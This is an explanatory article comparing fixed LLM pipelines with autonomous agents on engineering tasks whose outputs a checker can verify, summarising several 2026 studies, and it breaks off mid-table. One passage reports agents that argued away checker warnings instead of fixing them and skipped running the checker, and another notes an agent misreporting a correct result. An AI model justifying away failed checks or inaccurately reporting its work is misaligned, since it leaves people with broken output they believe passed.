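# Fixed LLM pipelines and autonomous agents for engineering tasks with checkable answers

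## What is a fixed pipeline, what is an agent, and what is a deterministic engineering task?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text in response to a prompt. Engineers use LLMs to write things that other software must be able to read, such as machine control programs, simulator input files, database queries and business process diagrams. The model only writes, so the software around it, called the harness or scaffold, prepares the prompt, runs any tools and collects the result. The two broad ways to organise this work are a fixed pipeline, in which a programmer sets the order of model calls and tool calls in advance in code, and an agent, in which the model chooses the next tool call and decides when to stop.

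A deterministic engineering task is one whose output has a fixed format and can be marked right or wrong by a repeatable check. For example, a compiler accepts or rejects a program, and a test suite passes or fails. The program that performs the check is called the checker. Fixed pipelines and agents are easiest to compare on these tasks because the results can be checked automatically.

### Tokens, sampling, context and tool calls

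Models read and write text in tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. They produce one token at a time. At each step the model gives a numerical score to every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents behave differently from run to run, write the formula as

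p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting known as the temperature. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again. This random draw is sampling. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token, and at temperature zero the software usually just takes that token.

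Their worked example is a customer-support agent with four possible actions, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. (For simplicity, the example treats each action's name as one token.) The top action, looking up the customer's order, has a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. So at a temperature of 1, more than a third of runs on the same customer message would begin with a different action.

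The context is all the text the model receives in one call. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares it to a "working memory", separate from the model's training data. If a task takes several turns, the harness resends the earlier turns with each new one. The context therefore grows with each turn, as Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes, which is one reason agents are expensive to run.

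A tool call is a request from the model for the harness to do something, such as run a checker on a file. In the mechanism that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the programmer supplies a list of tools and the inputs each one accepts. The model can answer with a structured request that names a tool and gives its inputs. The harness, or in some cases the model provider's server, runs the tool and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. This repeats for as long as the model's replies contain tool requests. A model "chooses" an action in the sense that it generates tokens containing a request, which software parses and carries out.

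### Workflows and agents

The usual wording of the distinction comes from Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang. It defines workflows as systems that run models and tools along "predefined code paths", and agents as systems in which models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed pipeline is a workflow in this sense.

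The word "agent" used to be loosely defined. When the software developer Simon Willison asked for definitions on Twitter, he received 211, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. By September 2025, he thought technical usage had settled. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) proposed that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" and noted that Anthropic had already adopted the "tools in a loop" part.

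The short definition is handy but can mislead, because ordinary code can also loop. Schluntz and Zhang's workflows include the "evaluator-optimizer", in which one model call writes a draft, another criticises it, and the two repeat. *Workflow vs. Agent*, an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, therefore distinguishes workflows from agents by who controls the next action while the system is running, rather than by whether it loops. By that test, a retry rule that a programmer wrote is still part of a script, however many times it runs.

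Some systems are hard to classify as either workflows or agents. Schluntz and Zhang count a system as a workflow even when a central model splits the task into subtasks that no programmer could list beforehand and hands them to other models. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, a survey by Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), places systems on a spectrum according to how much of their structure the designers fix before deployment and how much is determined for a particular run or during it. The spectrum is probably more accurate, but the two categories are good enough for comparing two given systems, as long as one keeps track of everything else that differs between them.

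### One library loan, four arrangements

An interlibrary loan illustrates the differences. The example comes from *tok* (Deja, 2026), a paper on a more compact notation for Business Process Model and Notation (BPMN) diagrams. BPMN is a standard for drawing processes as diagrams, which software stores as XML, a text format built from nested tags. In the example, a reader requests a book and a librarian searches the catalogues. If the library holds the book, the librarian points the reader to the local copy. Otherwise, the librarian orders it from another library.

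The finished model has one lane for the reader and one for the librarian, with eight elements (a start, four tasks, a decision and two ends) and seven arrows between them. It takes 134 tokens in Deja's notation, 699 as BPMN XML, and 2,173 if the XML file also stores the coordinates of the drawing. Much of the XML is bookkeeping, such as identifiers and references that have to match, so there are many places to make a mistake. Suppose the task is to turn the written description into this XML.

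The simplest arrangement is a single call to the model. The prompt contains the description and perhaps a page of instructions on BPMN, the model returns a file, and the harness saves it. If the model omits the arrow from "Point to the local copy" to the end of the process, the saved file lacks that arrow. The programmer has already decided that the work ends here, so there is no next step to choose.

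A chain divides the work among several calls. The first call might list the people and their tasks, the second might put the tasks in order and find the decision, and the third might write the XML. Each call has an easier job than the single call had, which is Schluntz and Zhang's reason for building chains. Code runs the calls in the same order for every process description. The programmer can add a check between two steps, which Schluntz and Zhang call a gate, to make sure the work is still on track. But if the first call overlooks the librarian, a plain chain has no way to send the work back to that call.

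In a check-and-retry loop, code runs a checker on the finished XML. If the checker finds a fault, the code sends the checker's messages to the model and asks for a corrected version, up to a set limit, which was four attempts in Deja's experiment. Deja shows the two warnings that result from the missing arrow. One is about a path without an end event and names the task "locate", and the other is that the end event "located" cannot be reached from the start. Together they give the model a good indication of where the fault is. Code still determines every next step, ending the run if there are no messages and having the model try again if there are some.

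An agent receives the same description and a list of tools, one of which runs the checker. The LLM chooses each step, including when to finish. It may write the XML, call the checker, read the warnings, repair the arrow and check again, which would look almost the same as a run of the loop. It may also look up a rule of the standard first, check half of the XML before writing the rest, or submit a file without checking it. The harness normally sets an outer limit, which was 12 LLM calls in Deja's experiment.

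### Feedback and control are separate switches

The model gains freedom at each stage from the single call to the agent, but the four arrangements differ in two ways, so they don't form a single scale. The first is feedback, which is whether the result of a check on the model's output enters the context of a later call. The second is control, which is whether code or the model determines the next step.

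| Arrangement | Does the model see the result of a check? | Who decides the next step? | What ends the run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call | No | Code | The reply |
| Chain of calls | No | Code | The last step in the script |
| Check-and-retry loop | Yes | Code | A clean check, or the attempt limit |
| Agent | Yes, if it calls the checker | The model | The model's final answer, or the call limit |

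A gate in a chain lets code halt a bad run, but it does not by itself count as feedback because the model receives no information about what was wrong. The remaining combination is control without feedback. *Workflow vs. Agent* describes systems of this kind, in which the model drafts a plan for the whole task and code then executes it exactly.

If an agent beats a chain that has no feedback, the result cannot show whether the gain came from feedback or from letting the model control its steps. The model may have planned well, or it may only have seen an error message, in which case a dozen lines of retry code would have worked as well. Measuring the effect of control requires comparing the agent with a check-and-retry loop that uses the same checker. Measuring the effect of feedback requires comparing that loop with a system that has no feedback, although the loop also benefits from extra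 attempts.

Few experiments vary only who controls the loop. Deja comes closer than most, comparing a loop run by code with agents on the same process descriptions, with the same four models and the same final judge. But the two sides also differ in their instructions and tools, and the agents that wrote in the new notation used a later release of the checker with four additional warnings. Deja acknowledges this and describes the comparisons as measuring "packages".

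### A checkable answer is not a repeatable output

In "deterministic engineering task", "deterministic" describes the check, not the model, whose output may differ on every run. The checker must give the same file the same verdict each time, so a checker that runs a randomised simulation needs a fixed random seed.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but does not reliably remove it. APIs for hosted models are still not deterministic at that setting, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of models, reports that the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open-weight model and got 80 different completions. The completions differ because computers round the sums they calculate, so the order of the additions affects the last digits. *How Much Determinism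 Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that this order depends on which other requests the server processes in the same batch. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then differ too. When the lab used software that made the calculation independent of the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

Engineers can therefore get much closer to repeatable outputs, at least on hardware they control. But repeatability has little to do with correctness. A system may leave out the same arrow every time. Another may produce ten XML files with different identifiers in ten runs, all of which describe the loan correctly.

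Random variation can change more in an agent than in a pipeline. An unlucky token in a pipeline can spoil the text of one step, but the next scripted step still runs, whereas in an agent the same token can replace a call to the checker with a final answer. *LLM-as-Code* (2026), which argues for keeping control flow in ordinary code, objects that in agents "every step rides on a sampled decision". Hydari and Iqbal add that some variation comes from sources that temperature settings don't control, such as a database that has changed since the last run or a tool that times out. They recommend judging such systems by success rates over many runs, because a single run is often too little evidence.

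### Valid and correct

A checker tests only what it was built to test. An output is valid if it passes the format or compile check, and correct if it also does what the task asked. For Deja's judge, a BPMN file is valid if it conforms to the official XML schema, breaks none of a standard checking program's correctness rules, has a start and an end, and has arrows only between elements that exist.

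The library loan shows that a file can satisfy every one of these conditions and still describe the wrong process. Suppose the model swaps the labels "yes" and "no" on the two arrows that leave the question "Is the book held locally?". The file would still pass, but a librarian who followed it would order books from elsewhere when they are on the shelf, and point readers to copies that the library does not own. A check-and-retry loop would stop at this file and report success, and an agent that relied on the same checker would get no warning of the error.

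Deja acknowledges that a valid model can still misrepresent the text. To partly assess correctness, the study also compares the names and order of the activities in each model with a human-prepared reference. Even this measure would miss the swapped labels, since the activities and their order remain the same. In other engineering tasks, automatic checks can cover more than form. A test suite runs the program and checks what it does, and a checker for database queries can compare the rows a query returns with the expected ones. A high share of "successful" outputs may therefore mean much less in one experiment than in another, depending on whether the checker examined the output's form or its behaviour.

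## Which does better when the two are compared directly?

Neither fixed pipelines nor agents do better on every task. In three controlled studies from 2026, agents matched a check-and-retry loop on process models but used roughly two to three times as many tokens, did much worse than a fixed pipeline on code-analysis queries, and did better than a single model call on scheduling models. The results are hard to combine because each study varied something different between its systems.

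### Process models: a loop against an agent

Deja's comparison of a loop with agents used 87 written process descriptions, 42 from the PET dataset and 45 from the PMo dataset. It tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two models with downloadable weights, gpt-oss 120B and Beam. Each model wrote every process both in BPMN XML, which was in its training data, and in Deja's compact notation, tok, which was new to it.

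The loop's prompt contained a one-page guide to the notation with one worked example, and the model had at most four attempts. The agent received the same page, a short list of instructions and one tool, the checker, and could make at most 12 model calls. Deja calls these instructions "lean" because another version of the agent had a much longer set. The table gives the results in tok, with PET first and PMo second in each cell.

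| Model | Valid, loop | Valid, lean agent | Tokens per run, loop | Tokens per run, lean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.8% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 7,700 / 8,700 | 17,400 / 17,300 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.6% / 95.6% | 100% / 100% | 13,600 / 13,100 | 28,300 / 23,700 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 85.7% / 91.1% | 97.6% / 97.8% | 11,700 / 12,100 | 35,700 / 38,600 |
| Beam | 96.4% / 93.3% | 100% / 97.8% | 13,500 / 15,600 | 35,900 / 32,600 |

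The agent used 1.8 to 3.2 times as many tokens as the loop. Almost all of the extra tokens were input, since the agent generated at most about 500 more tokens per run. An agent needs at least two turns, one to call the checker and one to finish, and both include the instructions and tool definitions. The loop often ended after a single attempt. The difference in cost was smaller. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a run on one dataset cost 2.4 cents with the agent and 1.6 cents with the loop, and a run on the other cost 2.2 cents with the agent and 1.9 cents with the loop.

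None of the differences in validity was statistically significant, but this is only limited evidence that the two approaches perform equally well. Deja corrected for all 96 of its tests together, which makes it hard for any single difference to reach significance. Elsewhere in the study, a 14-point gap was not significant after the same correction, although its uncorrected 95% interval ran from 6 to 24 points. The rise of gpt-oss 120B from 85.7% to 97.6% on PET, and its smaller rise on PMo, may therefore be real. The two Claude models had almost no room to improve.

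In BPMN XML, the loop produced a valid file for every description with every model, so the lean agent could at best match it. With gpt-oss 120B on PET, the agent's validity rate was slightly lower, at 97.6%, and it used 38,900 tokens per run compared with the loop's 6,500. The loop had an advantage here because its checker applied the same kinds of rules as the final judge, while the agents used the checker that comes with tok.

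The lean agent was also no more faithful to the descriptions than the loop. Both scored between about 0.35 and 0.55 in tok on Deja's 0-to-1 score for agreement with the human reference, with no significant difference between them. Giving the model control did little to reduce errors that the checker could not detect.

How Deja set up the agent mattered more than the choice between agent and loop. The longer instructions for tok ran to about 1,950 words and had the model fetch the one-page guide through a tool, which added tokens to every later turn. Agents with these instructions used 1.7 to 2.8 times as many tokens as the lean ones and did not produce valid output more often.

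The longer instructions for BPMN XML had a different fault, in that they let the model justify a warning instead of fixing it. With them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell to 83.3% valid on PET, and gpt-oss 120B, which called the checker less than once per run on average, fell to 73.8%. With the lean instructions, gpt-oss 120B called the checker three times per run and reached 97.6%. A fixed loop cannot fail this way, because code runs the check every time and determines what counts as passing.

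As a lean agent writing BPMN XML, Beam produced valid files for only about 24% of the descriptions, although it had produced valid XML every time in the loop. It failed because nearly all of its calls to the checker arrived without the document. Deja traced the fault to the name of the tool's input field. When the field was called "xml", the document usually went missing, but when it was renamed "text", the same document arrived in all three trials. This tells us little about Beam's ability to model processes, but it is a real disadvantage of agents, since in a loop ordinary code, rather than the model, passes the file to the checker.

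### Code-analysis queries: a pipeline that narrows what the model writes

The clearest win for a fixed pipeline comes from *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026), a study of answering questions about source code. Joern is a tool that turns a program into a graph and answers queries about it, such as which methods are public or how data moves through the program. The queries are written in CPGQL, a specialised language that appears rarely in models' training data. Narasimhan wrote 20 questions about two Java projects and compared three ways of answering them.

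In direct generation, the model writes the CPGQL query, with a syntax guide and examples in the prompt. In the typed form, the model isn't shown the query language. It fills in a JSON object, which is text made of named fields, and a program called the mapper turns the fields into a query. In both arrangements, code returns error messages to the model and allows three attempts. The agent has five tools, including one that finds methods and one that traces data, and up to ten steps to reach an answer.

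The table shows how often the result matched the reference answer, over three runs of each question.

| Model | Direct query | Typed form and mapper | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | no usable result |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

One question is how user input reaches the database query in a method called processOrder. In the typed form, the model selects "data_flow" as the query type and gives a parameter of processOrder as the starting point and a call named "execute" as the end point. Choosing "execute" still requires knowing that Java programs usually send database queries through a method of that name. The mapper then picks the right query template and inserts the names. The form offers only five query types, ten output columns and three kinds of end point, so filling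 it in is closer to classification than to programming.

Between 98% and 100% of the direct queries ran without an error, but most still returned the wrong result. Retries did not fix these queries because they produced no error message to send back. The typed form helped mainly by preventing such mistakes, rather than syntax errors.

The results by question type support this explanation. On Qwen 2.5 72B, the typed form raised the success rate from 33% to 71% on questions about data flow, for which it has dedicated start and end fields. It made little difference on questions about program structure (52% to 57%) and none on questions that combined the two (44% in both cases).

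Small models gained less because they often filled in the form wrongly. Only 65% of the runs with Qwen 2.5 7B and 53% of those with Llama 3.1 8B produced a form that the mapper could use and Joern could run. Of these usable runs, 54% and 66% respectively gave the right answer, about as good as the 72B model. Easier questions may be overrepresented among them, but the form itself seems to have been the obstacle. As a remedy, Narasimhan suggests constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break the required format.

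A narrow format does not always help. Tok is also more compact and regular than the XML it replaces, yet gpt-oss 120B wrote valid XML for every description in Deja's loop and valid tok for only 85.7% of those in PET. Familiarity probably explains the difference. In Narasimhan's pipeline, the model writes JSON, which is familiar to it, and code produces the unfamiliar language, whereas the model has to write tok itself.

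#### Was the comparison fair to the agent?

The agent's score is low partly because of how it was scored. In the other two arrangements, the researcher ran the final query and compared its output with the reference. The agent had no single final query, so it was scored on a text answer, and it sometimes found the right result but misreported it. Accepting partial overlap raised the agent's score with Qwen 2.5 72B from 25% to 35%, which is still below direct generation's score under strict scoring.

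The mapper is a larger concern. Narasimhan wrote it by hand to cover every question in the test. A real user could ask something the form has no field for, and the pipeline could not answer until a programmer extended it, whereas a direct query or an agent could at least try. The 58.3% was therefore measured on questions known in advance. The agent also did not have the mapper as a tool. If it could have filled in the same form, the comparison would have shown whether it lost because it controlled its own steps or because it had worse tools.

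The sample is also small, with 20 questions each run three times at temperature zero, and repeats of one question are not independent evidence. The typed form on Qwen 2.5 72B solved 13 of the 20 questions at least once, and the agent solved six, all among those 13. The agent results for Llama 3.3 70B are missing because 36 of its 60 runs failed on rate limits or badly formatted tool calls. All four models date from 2024, and tool use has improved greatly since then. Deja's agents, except Beam in XML, had no comparable trouble.

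Narasimhan attributes the agent's failure to compounding errors. If each step is right 90% of the time, a chain of four steps is right about 66% of the time. This calculation holds only if no later step corrects an earlier one. Agents are supposed to be able to make such corrections but, judging by the logs, these agents rarely did. On Qwen 2.5 72B, the agent used all ten steps without reaching an answer in eight of the 60 runs, and in others it drew wrong conclusions from long tool results. The agent used eight times as many tokens as the typed form on average, and about 19 times as many per correct result.

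### Scheduling models: documentation and division into stages

Agents look much better in a study of production scheduling. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) asked models to write constraint programs, which describe a schedule through variables and rules, such as "a machine does one job at a time". A solver then searches for the best schedule that obeys the rules. The six problems ranged from a bottling line to a warehouse cell with two automated vehicles and two robots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each attempted every problem three times, which gave 54 scripts for each arrangement.

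The researchers ran each script once, as the model had written it. A script counted as correct only if it finished without an error and its objective value (the shortest total time, for example) matched that of their own reference model. They then fixed the coding errors in the failed scripts by hand, without changing the mathematics, to find out how many had described the problem correctly.

| Arrangement | Correct as written | Correct after repair of coding errors | Tokens per run | Time per run |
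|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 14.8% | 68.5% | 12,000 | 142 s |
| One agent with documentation | 33.3% | 77.8% | 440,000 | 258 s |
| Two stages with documentation | 59.3% | 77.8% | 730,000 | 370 s |

Most of the gain came from correct use of the solver's programming interface. Coding errors alone took 54 percentage points off the direct call, 44 off the single agent and 19 off the two-stage arrangement. Without those errors, the three arrangements differ by only nine points, so better mathematics explains little of the gain. Feedback from running the script cannot explain it either, because no model saw the result of a run.

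The documentation tools are one likely cause. Both agent arrangements could search 333 reference entries and 23 solved examples, and they were instructed to look up every function before using it. If a name did not exist, the tool reported it as missing. In one run the agent looked up 15 names, learned that three were unknown, and found that it had assigned two of them to the wrong module. This is a limited check because it covers the parts the model plans to use, not the finished script.

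Documentation cannot be the whole explanation, because the single agent had the same tools and still made coding errors when implementing most of its correct formulations. The best arrangement differs by dividing the work into two stages. One model call, without tools, writes out the mathematics, the database queries and a plan, and an agent then turns this specification into code. Because the order of the stages is fixed in advance, this is a short pipeline with an agent inside it, although Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues call it a multi-agent workflow. The 26-point gain over the single agent is therefore evidence for a division of work chosen by the designers, not for giving the model more freedom.

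The experiment does not separate these causes cleanly. It did not test a direct call with documentation in the prompt or a two-stage arrangement without documentation. The budgets for the direct call and the two-stage arrangement also differed by a factor of about 60. Each call could produce at most 15,000 tokens, so writing the formulation and the script in separate calls allowed more space. Some scripts from single calls broke off before the end.

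The most important omission is a check-and-retry loop. Of the 104 scripts that failed, 89 stopped with an explicit error or were visibly unusable. Minimal repairs made 63 of the 104 correct and shrank the gap between the direct call and the two-stage arrangement from 44 points to nine. People who knew the right answer made the repairs, so a model working from error messages would probably fix fewer. Still, adding a loop to the direct call might have closed much of the gap. It would not have solved the hardest warehouse problem, on which all 27 scripts failed as written and only four were correct after repair.

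#### Who should choose the documentation?

An experiment on cloud configuration helps to separate the effect of having documentation from the effect of letting the model control the lookup. Jouini (2026), in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, tested models on 186 tasks in Terraform, a language for describing servers, databases and other cloud resources. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 14.0% of the tasks without documentation and 32.8% when code fetched documentation before the model started. It solved 45.7% when it worked as an agent and chose what to look up, a significant improvement over the fixed lookup (p = 0.004). The model received no feedback from a checker on its output in any of the three setups.

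Documentation therefore accounts for 19 of the 32 points gained. Letting the agent choose what to look up accounts for at most the other 13. Some of those 13 may come from the search method instead, because the code searched by keyword while the agent searched by similarity of meaning.

A second agent, which used a different documentation tool, reached 42.5% and also beat the pipeline significantly, so the search method probably does not fully explain the agents' advantage.

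However, when Jouini used an automatic optimiser to choose a worked example for the prompt, a fixed pipeline with no documentation lookup solved 45.2% of the tasks, practically the same as the agent. The optimiser trained on 124 tasks, some of which may also have been in the test. When the agent could retry up to three times using the checker's messages, it solved 62.9% of the tasks but took more than five times as long.

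### The same model and tools under different control

Planning problems offer a more direct test of whether a fixed pipeline or an agent should decide the next step. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) had a model translate written planning problems into PDDL, a language that describes each available action, its conditions and its effects. A conventional planner then searched for a sequence of actions that reached the goal. The 106 test problems came from four domains, including operating elevators and moving coloured rings between pegs. A run succeeded only if the plan worked in a separate simulation that the model could not consult.

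The agent could create, read and edit PDDL files, check their syntax, run the planner and ask another model call to criticise the plan. The fixed version had the same tools and model, DeepSeek v4 Flash. Its code had the model write the domain file and fix its syntax, do the same for the problem file, run the planner, and then criticise the plan and revise, for five rounds. Both versions therefore had feedback. The agent solved 95 of the 106 problems and the fixed version solved 60, with the agent ahead in all four domains.

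This is the strongest evidence here that letting the model control the process can help, but the two versions also differed in other ways. The agent kept its earlier turns in context and could edit a few lines, while the fixed version started each call without that history and rewrote whole files. As a result, the agent used over four times as many input tokens (173,000 against 39,300 per run) but produced only 57% as many output tokens. The fixed version also seems to have had no way to stop early, so it could keep revising a file that was already correct.

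Other results in the study suggest that the fixed version was a weak competitor. An agent without the separate feedback tools solved 68 problems, more than the fixed version solved with all of those tools, although the agent's editing tool still rejected changes that broke the syntax. When the model reasoned step by step and wrote the plan itself, without PDDL, it solved 79. A fixed pipeline that kept its history, made small edits and stopped when the plan passed might have done much better. Laule and colleagues acknowledge that many other fixed designs are possible and call the evidence preliminary. They also ran each problem only once.

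Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ControlScope*, tested a narrower difference in control. They paused a running program at a given point and either let it continue or allowed a model to replace the unfinished part. The unchanged program completed 13 of 20 file-handling tasks. When the reviewing model could replace the unfinished part, the total was 15 or 16 with a reasoning model and between 10 and 13 with a faster mode. In two of the failed runs, the model had written a replacement that would have worked, but then interrupted it with another revision.

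### Which switch does each study isolate?

| Comparison | Who controls the steps? | Does the model see feedback on its output? | What else changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deja: loop or agent | Changes | Yes on both sides, if the agent calls the checker | Instructions, tools, checker version |
| Narasimhan: direct query or typed form | Code on both sides | Error messages on both sides | Form of the output |
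| Narasimhan: typed form or agent | Changes | Yes on both sides, in different forms | Tools, form of the output, scoring |
| Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues: direct call or one agent | Changes | No on both sides | Access to documentation |
| Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues: one agent or two stages | Code adds a fixed first stage | No on both sides | Number of calls, token budget |
| Laule and colleagues: fixed order or agent | Changes | Yes on both sides | History, editing, number of calls |

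None of the three main studies completely isolates the effect of control, though Deja's comes close. Their results differ largely because the agents were compared with pipelines of very different quality. Deja's loop already produced valid files almost every time, so an agent had little room to improve the results and added cost. Narasimhan's pipeline included a hand-written mapper that did the hardest part of the job. The direct call in the scheduling study had no documentation and no second attempt, so almost any help would have improved on it.

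None of the three isolates the effect of feedback either, since each gave it to both sides or to neither. *SimuVerity* (2026) isolates it for an agent, Claude Opus 4.8 running in Claude Code, that builds models in Simulink, a program for simulating engineering systems. On ten tasks that the agent normally did well, removing its ability to run simulations, but not its tools for building and compiling models, cut its average score from 78.46 to 7.88. The choice of tasks exaggerates the effect, because scores that start high can do little but fall. The agent also failed to deliver any model in almost half of the runs without simulation, so it lost more than the chance to correct finished work. Even so, the drop of about 71 points is far larger than any gap between a loop and an agent in the studies above, apart from the one involving Beam's failed tool calls.

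## Is it the feedback that helps, or the extra attempt?

Small models benefit mostly from the extra attempt. After a failure, a small model usually does at least as well starting again from the original prompt as it does after seeing its failed output and the error message. Stronger models can gain more from detailed feedback than from extra attempts alone, but few studies of them compare the two.

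### Why any retry raises the success rate

Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of its attempts, and code lets it try up to five times, stopping at the first output that passes the check. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success on a single attempt. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.3 and k = 5, the chance of success is 83%. The model has learned nothing about its mistakes, yet its success rate has almost tripled.

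A check-and-retry loop should be credited only with its improvement over the same number of attempts made without feedback. The usual control is blind resampling, in which code sends the original prompt again without showing the model its failed attempt. The code still runs the checker to decide whether to try again, so blind resampling also needs a checker.

The formula cannot replace this control, because tasks differ in difficulty. If a model solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and the other half never, its average is still 30%, but five attempts solve only 49% of the tasks. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) gives a real case with 320 Python tasks that a model with 7 billion parameters (7B) had failed to repair. One fresh attempt solved 10.9% of them. If every task had that chance of being solved, six attempts would have solved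 50%, but they solved 26%.

Some studies still omit the control of fresh attempts without feedback. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (2026) reports that feedback from a proof checker raised the share of correct proofs from 56.4% in the models' first responses to 79.7% in their final revisions. Opus gained most, going from 54.5% to 97.5%. It probably made some use of the feedback to gain 43 points, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that gain fresh attempts would have achieved.

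### The early debate over self-correction

The idea that models could improve their own work spread in 2023. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues had a model criticise and rewrite its output, and in *Reflexion*, Shinn and colleagues had agents describe their failures before trying again. Verma (2026) notes in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* that both reported gains over systems that did not iterate.

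Huang and colleagues (2024) found that models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without outside information, and that trying to do so can make them less accurate. A compiler or test suite supplies that information. Even in loops that have one, Olausson and colleagues (2024) found that the gains from self-repair were modest once they counted the compute used for each repair, and that drawing more independent samples often did as well. GPT-4 benefited substantially from repair, but GPT-3.5 often did not.

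### Showing a small model its failed program

Verma's study tests which part of the feedback has an effect. It used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5B, 3B and 7B) on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. Each model wrote a first program at temperature zero. If the program failed, the model had up to eight retries at temperature 0.8, in one of four conditions:

- blind resampling, with nothing added to the original prompt
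- a placebo, which showed the failed program and said only that it was incorrect
- feedback, which showed the failed program with the failing input, the expected result and the actual result
- reflection, which added an instruction to explain the fault before rewriting the program

The placebo looks like the treatment but lacks the component being tested. The table gives the share of tasks solved after eight retries, with output tokens in brackets.

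| Model | First attempt | Blind resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% (63k) | 68.8% (90k) | 68.8% (129k) | 68.8% (345k) |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% (76k) | 70.9% (89k) | 73.5% (84k) | 74.3% (284k) |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% (49k) | 80.2% (59k) | 81.0% (55k) | 82.8% (122k) |

The 1.5B model scored 12 points higher with feedback than with no retry, but six points lower than with blind resampling. Blind resampling also used the fewest tokens with every model.

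The gap between blind resampling and the placebo measures the effect of seeing the failed program. Seeing it lowered the 1.5B model's score by 6.1 points (p = 0.006) and the 3B model's by 6.9 points (p < 0.001), while the 7B model's drop of 1.9 points was not significant. The gap between the placebo and feedback measures the effect of the test output, which added 0 points for the 1.5B model, 2.6 for the 3B and 0.8 for the 7B, none of them significant.

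#### Anchoring

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning that a model shown its earlier attempt tends to write something similar. In Verma's comparison of consecutive attempts, 2% to 14% of blind retries were nearly identical in text to the attempt before, compared with 33% to 68% of retries where the model saw its failed program. Asking the model to reflect first cut this copying by about a third, but it used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many output tokens as blind resampling, with no significant gain over it. The copying may not cause the failures, since a model that can't produce a better solution would also repeat itself.

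Two other explanations fit less well. One is that small models perform poorly with longer prompts. When Verma added two solved programs from other tasks to the prompt, scores did not change significantly, although this test differed in using correct programs and first attempts. The other is that the models ran in a compressed form, but the uncompressed 1.5B model showed a similar loss. Two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another company, also did worse when shown their failed programs, so the harm is not limited to Qwen models.

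Verma also reports that the penalty for seeing failed programs shrinks as first attempts improve. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved 20% of the tasks on its first attempt and lost 13.8 points, while Qwen 7B solved 71% and lost 1.9. Verma's explanation is that a stronger model's failed program is usually a better starting point, so staying close to it does less damage.

However, part of this trend arises because only failed tasks get a retry, and better models fail fewer tasks. Qwen 7B failed 110, while DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B failed about 300. As a share of failed tasks, the penalty was 7% with Qwen 7B and between 11% and 18% in the other five configurations. The evidence that anchoring harms better models less therefore comes largely from one model.

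### When the content of the feedback matters

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, did find a benefit from real test results, using even smaller models (0.5B to 1.5B) and harder tasks. The study used 290 pairs of a model and a Python task that the model had failed in all eight earlier samples. Each condition then allowed four more attempts.

Models that saw only their failed program solved 8 of the 290. When they also saw up to six of the tests it had failed, they solved 26. When generic advice in the same layout replaced the test results, they solved 11. The difference between 26 and 11 is significant (p = 0.004), so the benefit did not come merely from more text in the prompt.

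But blind resampling also solved 26, so the test results only made up for the harm of showing the failed program. The task selection did not favour blind resampling, since plain sampling had already failed eight times on each task.

Blind resampling and the condition with test results solved mostly different tasks, each solving 20 that the other did not. But two versions of blind resampling that differed only by a short instruction also had different outcomes on 33 tasks, so most of the split is probably chance and gives little reason to use both methods. The benefit of real test results over generic advice is also uncertain. In a separate sample of 60 combinations, the test results did better on one and worse on three.

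İşcan and Verma both ran their retries at a temperature of 0.8, so temperature does not explain why only İşcan found this benefit. Other differences between the studies could matter. İşcan gave the models their best program so far and several failed tests, and used only tasks that repeated sampling had failed to solve.

#### The same pattern in formal proofs

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, found a similar pattern in a larger model. The model had to prove hard competition mathematics problems in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only complete and correct proofs. For each problem, they kept one failed proof and let the model try four more times. Every prompt contained the problem and an instruction to write a correct proof. The table shows how many problems the model solved at least once, depending on what else was in the prompt.

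| Added to the prompt | Qwen3.6-27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 34 |
| Its failed proof | 18 | 14 |
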